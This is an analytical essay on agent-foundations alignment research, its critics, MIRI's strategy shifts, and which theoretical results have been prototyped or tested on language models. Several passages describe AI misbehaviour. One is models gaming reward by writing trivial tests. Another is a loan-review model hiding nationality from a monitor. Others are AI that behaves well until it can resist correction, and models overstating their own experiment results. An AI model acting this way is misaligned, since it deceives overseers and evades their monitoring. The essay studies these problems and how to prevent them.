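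Rice and Manheim also distinguish between building a safe agent and predicting whatever agents other people build. A theory for builders needs only one system that people can understand and predict well enough to trust, but a theory for predicting all systems needs this to be true of every system, which is much harder. Builders could in principle choose a design that suits the theory. But AI companies have already chosen neural networks, so researchers whose theory does not cover those networks would have to persuade the companies to start again.

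In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety, gave the theory about a 25% chance of applying to advanced AI. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. The closest precedent was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent that learns to act in any computable environment, but it did not seem to have been applicable to real systems. Dewey also worried that practical approximations would lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Airbus had this problem when it reduced a satellite controller from 75 states to eight.

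Soares replied that AIXI had limited influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. He preferred the precedents of Bayes, Shannon and Turing, whose basic theory is still useful in machine learning. Their theories were very influential, but they are among the most successful in history, so they are weak evidence of how much influence a typical theory will have.

### Failures that look like success

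Wentworth's argument for the second premise starts from a simple plan in which people label an AI's actions as good or bad and developers train it to do the good ones. The plan can fail because the AI learns to do things that look good to the people labelling them, or because it learns a goal that matches the labels only in situations like those in training. In both cases the results look fine at first, but by Goodhart's law, a stand-in for what people want stops being reliable once someone optimises hard for it.

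Wentworth thinks an exact enough definition can avoid the problem. His example is a secure device that leaks a radio signal. Suppose its internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leaked signal Y is X². The correlation between them is zero, so an engineer who tests only for correlation will approve the device. But an eavesdropper who receives Y = 0 knows that X is 0. Mutual information measures everything that one signal reveals about another:

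I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

Here the mutual information is about 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits that X contains. If the engineer instead makes it zero, no method will let an eavesdropper learn anything about X from Y alone. The device might still leak X through its power consumption, because the guarantee covers only Y, just as an H-infinity guarantee covers only the errors the engineer has specified.

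Wentworth concedes that people sometimes succeed without such definitions. Markets gave factories reasons to make good nails long before economists modeled markets mathematically, and one kind of encryption was obviously secure before anyone could prove it. But people also got markets and encryption badly wrong many times, and he fears that developers who make a comparable mistake with AI will not find out until it is too late.

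How much this matters depends on whether dangerous failures come with warning signs. Dewey saw a good chance that some would appear first in weaker systems, where researchers could learn from them. He made an important exception for an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop people from correcting it. Soares thought that if a careful team's system had a serious flaw, the team was more likely to build something that didn't work, or to see that the system was misaligned and be unable to fix it, than to cause a catastrophe.

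Soares and Fallenstein illustrate unexpected results with a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation limited to the features that seemed relevant would not have contained this solution. The example supports Soares and Fallenstein's warning about simplified tests, but Bird and Layzell discovered the solution by building and testing the circuit, without a theory of agents.

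Dewey's main alternative was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, and he was about 75% confident that this kind of research was more promising than agent foundations. He based this view heavily on Christiano's writing. Christiano argued that an AI needs "only the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that they would not approve of it killing a user. An AI that starts with a roughly right understanding of what people want will ask them and avoid manipulating them, so its understanding should improve over time.

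Wentworth's first kind of failure directly challenges this plan, because an AI trained on human approval may learn to win approval without deserving it. A commenter on Dewey's assessment suspected that Christiano's approach looked more promising only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano replied that his approach was easier to criticise, since he was already writing code for it, and that its problems would also arise for MIRI's. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours simple explanations, has reliability problems much like those of machine learning. If he is right, developers cannot escape these problems by switching to agent foundations, but work on the problems could help both approaches.

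### Mathematics about agents that do not exist yet

Altair thinks agent foundations researchers already know the relevant laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and need to work out what phenomena will follow. For example, they might ask how many kinds of learning system would seek power as a means to other goals. He contrasts this with ordinary science, which usually starts with an observed phenomenon and looks for the laws behind it. He also distinguishes it from ordinary mathematics, which can study any consistent set of axioms, because he wants to understand something in the real world. He sees no use for experiments because powerful agents don't exist yet, would be too dangerous to create for study, and differ from current models in the respects he cares about.

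Altair's favourite precedent is the theory of computation. Alan Turing worked out in 1936 what any computer could and could not do, and Altair doubts that experiments played any part. Physicists also developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer. A commenter on *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* makes the same case more bluntly, saying that nobody can experiment on superintelligence before it exists.

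The critic who replied to Altair thought computation might be an exception in having an exact definition, because many other intuitive ideas have proved hard to define exactly. He also noted that researchers can already study two kinds of partial agent, people and current AI models. If the theory doesn't help explain either, he saw little reason to trust it for the first dangerous system, which may be just as untidy. A reader of Soares and Fallenstein's agenda had made a related objection in *MIRI's technical research agenda*, arguing that safety theory and AI capability would have to develop together and that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

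The history of control theory partly supports each side. Zames proved the small-gain theorem without experiments, but it took trials on realistic plants to make most theorists worry about LQG's stability margins. Researchers may therefore not need experiments to prove a theorem about agents, but experiments may still be the best way to find out whether its assumptions matter.

*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, a draft from June 2026, is harsher, calling the goal so far-fetched that none of the field's progress has made it feel closer. It also acknowledges that nobody has a principled argument that the task is impossible, and proposes looking for one because a failed attempt might suggest new directions. Feeling no closer to the goal is weak evidence that it is unachievable, because people working on a hard problem often cannot tell how far they are from solving it.

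### MIRI's change of strategy

Soares and Fallenstein wrote their agenda in 2014, when they believed smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away. They accepted that early work might be irrelevant, but thought making no preparations was much riskier.

MIRI's plans have changed several times. Its founders started it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. Agent foundations became a main focus in 2013. In *New paper* (2016), MIRI announced that it would devote about half of its research time to a new agenda on machine-learning systems. From 2017 it concentrated on a more engineering-heavy programme, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed".

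MIRI (2024) says it began to retreat from alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and turned to public communication and governance in 2023. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI explained that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. Its Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024, and Garrabrant and others planned to continue as independent researchers. In August, Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding.

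These decisions do not amount to a verdict on agent foundations. The programme that Soares called a failure in 2020 was the engineering-heavy one that had displaced agent foundations as the main focus. The 2024 strategy rested on a judgement about time, so it counts against the third premise much more than against the first two. Even so, after eleven years the field's main sponsor had seen no result that made it want to continue, and it had closed its team.

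### How much time the theory has

In the autumn of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The median answer was nine years, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, but one researcher answered 52, and most said less than ten. H-infinity control took 14 years to go from Zames's first presentation to a research aircraft, and agent foundations has yet to produce anything as definite as the problem Zames presented. A theory that needed 14 years from 2023 would arrive about five years after the median date.

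Dewey gave agent foundations a 10% chance of significantly helping to build aligned AI, after allowing for other alignment research, but this assumed that the theory was already highly mature. If there is a 30% chance of having enough time to develop it that far, the overall chance falls to 3%. Dewey still wanted MIRI to continue at about its 2017 size, because few other people would do the work if MIRI stopped, and a small chance of preventing a catastrophe can be worth funding.

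Slow research still has value when timelines seem short, because nobody knows how much time is left. A ten-year project could be useful if ten years remain, and the international halt that MIRI now seeks would make that more likely. But Yudkowsky and Soares no longer rely on present-day theorists to solve alignment. They think people should use such a pause to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

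AI systems might also do the mathematics faster. Soares and Fallenstein foresaw this and warned that some work is hard to delegate safely. People who understand probability theory can ask a machine for better approximations to it, but before the theory existed, nobody could have said exactly what they wanted. A machine that is good at proofs would therefore help most with problems that someone has already stated precisely, and much of agent foundations consists of trying to make problems that precise. A misaligned system would also have reasons to give bad advice about alignment.

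The possibility that dangerous systems will arrive soon also makes Altair's position on experiments harder to defend. If these systems are only a few years away, they will probably closely resemble models that researchers can study now. Altair's claim that he can learn little about dangerous agents from today's models is more plausible if those agents are a long way off.

### Who would carry the theory into engineering

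In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI's papers on agent design. Some reviewers found individual papers novel and impressive, but Dewey and his colleagues at Open Philanthropy came away with the impression that the research had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other technical work. Dewey took the lack of strong advocates among AI researchers as evidence against the theory itself.

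MIRI worked outside universities and wrote in an unfamiliar style, which could also explain the lack of interest. Dewey tested this explanation by looking at other topics MIRI had proposed, including how to specify human values and how to make AI systems correctable. Academics did take those up, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, made value alignment a central theme of his work. MIRI had proposed both kinds of problem, so its outsider status cannot explain the whole difference. However, Dewey considered MIRI's decision theory a significant advance in philosophy, and few philosophers had adopted it either.

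Since then, many alignment researchers have joined or worked with AI companies, so a lack of personal contact is no longer the obvious obstacle. Ngo's August 2026 retrospective, *What just happened?*, describes how alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade, through a "pragmatic" approach that helped the three leading companies. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes his complaint that the field traded "clarity in thinking about AGI for conformity to the ML ontology", meaning that researchers adopted machine learning's concepts at the expense of understanding artificial general intelligence.

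If Ngo is right, people moved into industry and left much of the theory behind. Someone who translates "agent" or "goal" into neural network terms has no agreed definition to check the translation against. John Doyle also had to translate theory when he rewrote robustness proofs in terms familiar to control engineers, but he could check that the new proofs established what he needed.

Applying decision theory to AI engineering might also do harm. Wei Dai, who has written extensively on decision theory, gave up research on it partly because he feared that it would speed up AI capabilities and leave less time for alignment. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that their work might make intelligent systems easier to build in general, but expected it to help more with building aligned ones. Dai's worry is an unusual objection to agent foundations because it applies only if engineers can use the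 theory.

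## What agent-foundations research has contributed to AI systems so far

Engineers have so far done very little with decision theory, although Wei Dai worried about what they would do with it. As of December 2026, there is no published evidence that any widely used AI system uses a result from agent foundations. But researchers have built small prototypes of several ideas from the field, and safety researchers at AI companies have tested related ideas on language models.

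| Result | What it provides | Furthest published use |
|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Probabilities for unproved mathematical statements | Basis for further theory |
| Quantilizers | A limit on how hard an agent pursues a flawed goal | Experiments in three simulated environments |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Worst-case choices over sets of probability distributions | Prototype that chooses between two options |
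| Assistance games | An assistant that is unsure what its user wants | Helping people build houses in a video game |
| MONA | Training that ignores an action's later rewards | Experiments on Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| World-model theorem | Proof that general agents have learned to predict their surroundings | A limit on what designers can build |
| Newcomb-like tests | Questions about choices that others can predict | Comparing language models |

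The first three came from MIRI's researchers or people it funded, and the other four came mostly from universities and AI companies working on related problems. A later method can resemble any of them without having been influenced by it. Better evidence of influence is a citation combined with use of the theory's definitions or formulas, or a person who worked on both the theory and the later method.

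### Logical induction

Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about provable mathematical statements. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Every provable statement follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian has to be certain of the 87,653rd digit of π without calculating it. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) looked for sensible probabilities for a reasoner that has not had time to do the calculation.

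"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day a slow theorem prover publishes more theorems, and the reasoner sets new prices. The traders that buy and sell at these prices are all the betting strategies that a computer can generate in polynomial time. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

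This condition has many consequences. Suppose the price of a statement keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents. A trader who buys one share at each low and sells it at each high gains at least 20 cents every time, so the total profit grows without limit. The criterion rules this out, so the price must eventually settle. By a similar argument, if no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

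Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. It combines all the traders into one firm, giving each a limited budget. On day n it searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The firm's total profit therefore never reaches $1.

The search works by brute force. Even 50 statements, priced to the nearest cent, would have about 10¹⁰⁰ possible price lists, and the search would have to check each list against about 10¹⁵ combinations of true and false. No one can calculate how long to wait for good answers, either. A formula for when the price of each provable statement comes close to $1 would let a computer decide which statements are provable, which is impossible in general. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". To use it, engineers would need a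 fast approximation that kept some of the guarantees, and a way to decide which statements are worth evaluating.

Tests of language models now use a similar idea. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) calculated the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against a model's forecasts. They counted a failure when the forecasts were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini failed for 58% of pairs of an event and its opposite. Models that were more consistent about conditional probabilities also tended to forecast better, with a correlation of 0.92 on those questions. But correcting a model's forecasts to pass one check did not reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks.

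Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about future stock returns. One model assigned probabilities of 40% and 38.33% to two separate ranges, but 81.67% to the two combined. A trader could buy bets on the two ranges at those odds, sell a bet on the combination, and gain 3.3 cents per dollar of payout whatever happened. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least, while accuracy varied much less.

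These tests mainly resemble logical induction rather than derive from it. Andrews and Sarkar base theirs on a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, whose 1937 work Garrabrant and colleagues also cite as a forerunner. Paleka and colleagues do not cite logical induction, although Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, who devised their method for correcting forecasts, had co-written *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which builds directly on Garrabrant's algorithm. Even so, de Finetti's theorem is enough to justify the tests. They also require the researcher to know how the questions are logically related, whereas the main achievement of logical induction is to handle relationships that nobody has proved yet.

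### Quantilizers

In November 2015 MIRI announced a paper by its research fellow Jessica Taylor on agents that optimise less strongly. She illustrated the danger of strong optimisation with an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, needs a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a competent person might take. It ranks these actions by how well they achieve the stated goal and picks at random from the best fraction q.

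A quantilizer chooses any action at most 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times as high. If the trusted distribution has an expected harm of 0.0001 and q is 0.01, the bound is 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. The quantilizer reaches this bound only if all the harmful actions are in the top 1%. An ordinary maximiser has no such bound, since the action it ranks highest may be harmful.

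Quantilizing gives weaker protection over a long task. An agent that makes 100 choices, each with a 1% bound on the chance of a disaster, could have a total chance of disaster of up to 100%. The designer could apply quantilizing to whole plans instead, but would then need a trusted distribution of whole plans. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant compare quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, and leave open where trusted distributions come from.

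*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compared quantilizers with ordinary optimisers and with agents that imitated human play, in three simulated tasks where agents were given a flawed score. Recordings of people playing the tasks served as the trusted distribution.

| Task | What the designer wanted | Score given to the agent | Quantilizer against imitation |
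|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reach the finish quickly | Distance to the right | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Hop forward without falling | Forward lean | Much better at q = 0.01 |
| Video Pinball | Score well without trapping the ball | Game score | Somewhat worse |

The optimisers exploited the flaw every time. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. Quantilizers did better than the optimisers in all three tasks but clearly beat imitation only in Hopper. Taylor's guarantee covered only the pinball task, so it did not predict where the method would help. Lack of data may be one reason, since with q = 0.01 a quantilizer has about 38 of Carey's 3,835 Hopper recordings to learn from but only about four of the 380 pinball recordings.

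Quantilizers have had some documented influence on other researchers. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues extended the method to agents that act repeatedly, and thanked Taylor for her comments. Google DeepMind's safety researchers cite her in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), but do not expect limiting optimisation to be worthwhile, because it makes an agent worse at everything. Engineers make the same objection to minimax. The DeepMind researchers raise it even though they know the theory and have a use for safer agents.

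Carey reports that a group working on robot planning independently reinvented quantilizing in 2017. Developers of language models often generate n answers and keep the one that a scoring program rates highest. This method has a similar guarantee, because an answer can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, so its probability of being chosen is at most n times its probability in a single sample. Developers can get this protection without having heard of Taylor, so their use of the method is not evidence that her theorem influenced them.

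### Infra-Bayesianism

An agent cannot hold an exact description of a world that contains it, so a Bayesian agent may give no probability to the truth and become confident in a false model. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to deal with this. The agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of one, and chooses the action whose worst-case expected reward across the set is highest. For example, a robot might have exact probabilities for how a cup will fall but only a range of possibilities for what a nearby person will do.

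Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, studied how quickly such an agent can learn which set describes its surroundings. They measure its regret against the reward that the best worst-case policy guarantees. In a task with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, the total regret grows no faster than

H√(S³AT)

apart from constants and logarithms. The previous bound was H²(SAT²)^(1/3). To cut the average regret per episode to a tenth, the new bound requires 100 times as many episodes, and the old one 1,000 times as many.

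The new bound is worse at first in large environments. Again leaving out constants, with 10 steps and 4 actions it becomes the better of the two after about 40 episodes if there are 10 states, and after about 400 million if there are 100. The algorithm is also too slow to use, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a fast one can achieve regret that grows with √T.

A team of 14 trainees and their mentor wrote what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested it on a choice between two slot machines. One gave 1 point 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time. In some simulated worlds, the better machine was a trap that occasionally took away 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to traps. The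 table gives the median regret for this agent and for Bayesian agents that always chose the machine with the higher expected reward.

| Worlds with a trap | Infra-Bayesian agent | Bayesian with accurate beliefs | Bayesian who expects traps in 1% of worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 (the same agent) |

The agent with a bad prior, shown in the last column, hit a catastrophe in 65% of runs when traps were common, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. The second row shows the infra-Bayesian agent's conservatism. When traps were rare, it used the worse machine almost every time.

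The comparison depends heavily on how wrong the Bayesian is. By these figures, choosing the better machine gains 0.4 points per round in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a trapped one, so a Bayesian who thought traps had more than about a 4% chance would also avoid it. Aryal and colleagues point out that in another of the team's experiments, a Bayesian who considered every possibility equally likely would have made the same choice as their agent. The results therefore show an advantage over Bayesians with extreme priors, but they show little about how the agent compares with ordinary ones.

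The prototype only handles problems in which actions have no lasting effect on the environment. Before engineers could use infra-Bayesianism for robots or language models, someone would have to make it work over many steps with neural networks. Engineers would also have to choose the set of distributions, which is as hard as choosing the error limits for an H-infinity controller.

### Helping with an unknown goal

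An assistance game is a game between a person and an AI assistant who share a goal that only the person knows. The assistant does best by watching the person, working out the goal, and helping once it is sure enough. Suppose a correct action earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. An assistant that is 55% sure of the right action expects to gain 0.1 points by acting now. If it could become 95% sure by watching one more move, it would expect to gain 0.9, so it has a reason to wait.

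An assistant in an assistance game earns points only for progress towards the real goal, not for human approval like a chatbot trained on it. This is meant to remove the incentive to deceive. Until recently, researchers had solved such games only with about ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant helps a player build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan.

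A standard learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early attempts to place a block were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm separates prediction from planning. A neural network predicts the plan and the player's next moves, and a search program uses these predictions to choose the assistant's action. The researchers also needed a realistic simulated player to train the assistant, which they based on 18 recorded sessions with five people.

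With this simulated player, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built only 3%. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. If a player broke one misplaced block, the assistant often removed the others.

Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their method with training on human approval, which they thought would be hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft. Their results therefore don't test the claim that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive. They suggest later applying the method to language models, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the task was completed. The second model would have to judge this correctly even when the assistant has fooled the user.

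### Taking away the incentive to tamper

Google DeepMind researchers have tested a related idea on language models. Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It gets 1 point for valid tests, whether they are thorough or trivial. If the tests are thorough, it gets another 0.6 points for a program that passes most of them. If they are trivial, it gets another full point for the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards, so it teaches the model to write trivial tests, which lead to a total of 2.0 points rather than 1.6.

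*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. Suppose a model's first step is to write tests, and thorough and trivial tests both earn an immediate reward of 1. If the overseer adds 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.1 for trivial ones, the totals are 1.8 and 1.1, and the model learns to write thorough tests. The overseer has to judge before seeing the results, because otherwise a trick that produces good-looking results would earn approval.

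In experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash, ordinary training raised the measured reward, but performance on a separate set of high-quality tests stayed low. MONA led to lower measured reward but better performance on those tests, across ten training runs for each method. In a second task, a model that reviewed loan applications learned under ordinary training to hide the applicant's nationality in its notes from a monitor that was looking for it, and MONA prevented this as well.

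A model trained with MONA cannot learn a good strategy whose value its overseer doesn't recognize, and it can still learn to deceive the overseer in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for much more capable systems and do not recommend it for present ones, whose mistakes they consider limited. The company's 2025 safety paper cites MONA as evidence that short-sighted training can prevent this kind of cheating.

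MONA has a documented link to the theory of idealised agents. Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what, to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. Tom Everitt, who had developed this analysis of incentives with colleagues, was also first author of the 2017 paper on quantilizers, which he wrote with Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI. But the theorem may only have explained the method, not led to it, because the formula plainly leaves out later rewards.

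### What capable agents must know

Everitt also co-wrote *General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment, however it is built. The proof shows how to recover those predictions from the agent's choices.

Suppose a robot can try a stuck door 100 times. A researcher lets it choose between two goals, that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times, and raises r until the robot's first action switches from pursuing the second goal to pursuing the first. If the switch happens at r = 30, the robot must be treating the chance of success on each try as about 30%. By repeating this for every action and state, the researcher can reconstruct the robot's model of its world. The estimates improve as the robot handles longer goals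 and fails less often.

This result is some of the best evidence that capable systems will have features a theory can predict. It does not establish that they will have consistent goals, because the researcher supplies the goals. The proof also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of a finite environment with fixed rules, which is not true of a language model browsing the web. In practice, the result is useful as a limit on design, like George Zames's results on feedback. At least under these assumptions, engineers cannot avoid the risks of world models by building a general agent without one.

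### Newcomb's problem as a test

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1. A predictor has already put $10 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would leave the open one. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since the choice cannot change what is in them. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because agents who do so usually find it full. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box earns $10α on average and taking both earns $(11 − 10α), so taking only the closed box is better when α is above 0.55.

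Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent made the better choice on either side of this threshold, but they had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Learning is harder in such problems. They cite a 2021 proof by James Bell and colleagues that learning algorithms which estimate the value of each action can settle only on choices that are still best when the predictor expects them. These algorithms can't settle on taking one box, because an agent that the predictor expects to take one box would get $11 by taking both.

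In *A Dataset of Questions on Decision-Theoretic Reasoning in Newcomb-like Problems* (2024), Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues tested language models from several companies on such problems. Some questions had an answer that all decision theorists accept, and others covered points on which they disagree. The models' answers to the disputed questions differed considerably, but each model's answers were fairly consistent across types of question. Models that did better on the questions with accepted answers favoured evidential decision theory more on the disputed ones.

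Oesterheld and colleagues expect Newcomb-like problems to become common as AI agents deal with one another. Two copies of the same model deciding whether to cooperate are in much the same position as the agent and predictor in Newcomb's problem, since each can expect the other to reason as it does. Decision theory directly supplied the test questions here, so it has clearly influenced how researchers evaluate language models. It is much less clear that a model's answers predict its behaviour, because a model can endorse a theory in conversation and act differently during a task. Developers would also have to decide which view they want a model to hold.

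### Funders and training programmes

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. It funds work in fields such as learning theory, complexity theory and game theory, as well as experiments on models. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and awarded its first 60 grants. Those projects have had less than a year to produce results, so the institute has mainly delivered money and a list of problems for academics who had not worked on alignment before.

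Another British body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan was for an AI system to prove that its actions would be safe according to a mathematical model of the world, and for the proof to be one that a simpler program could check. Such a proof is only as good as the model, the same weakness that LQG control had. Appel and Kosoy also acknowledge ARIA among the funders of their work on regret bounds.

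Training programmes have produced the most direct translations of theory into code. The infra-Bayesian agent came from SPAR, a programme that pairs trainees with experienced researchers, about six years after Kosoy and Appel introduced the theory. SPAR also brought together some of the people who wrote the consistency checks for forecasters. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair compares being asked for experiments to being asked why he hasn't "soldered up a prototype". The SPAR team built a prototype and measured a loss of performance in safe worlds, which would matter to an engineer.

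The Moonshot Alignment Program has a course on "applied agent foundations", in which participants find agent models that nobody has implemented, then build and test them. Its guide describes the gap between theory and implementation as "enormous". Participants can close part of this gap with small prototypes, as SPAR's trainees did, but neither programme gives them a client like the Navy officer whose question Abraham Wald worked on, and nobody has yet asked for an infra-Bayesian agent.

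### Whether AI mathematicians shorten the path

AI systems can now do some kinds of mathematics much faster than people. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

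Proof checking could help agent foundations by catching mistakes like the one in Adam's regret theorem, which stood for more than three years. AI systems could also work on questions that theorists have already stated exactly, such as whether a fast algorithm can match Appel and Kosoy's regret bound. In control theory, about eight years passed between Zames's first presentation of the H-infinity problem and formulas simple enough to teach. Much of that work was solving a well-defined problem, which today's AI systems might have done in weeks.

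AI models have been less successful at inventing methods that work in practice. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

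The two tasks correspond to different parts of the path from theory to use, although the contrast is only suggestive because the models and budgets differed. Axiom's agents had a known theorem and a program that could reject any faulty step. Epoch's models had to decide what to try and judge from experiments whether it had worked. Taylor's question about where trusted distributions come from and the choice of a set for an infra-Bayesian agent are both closer to Epoch's task. AI may save little time on these problems until researchers can state what a good answer would look like, and the overstated reports are a reason not to let the models judge their own answers.
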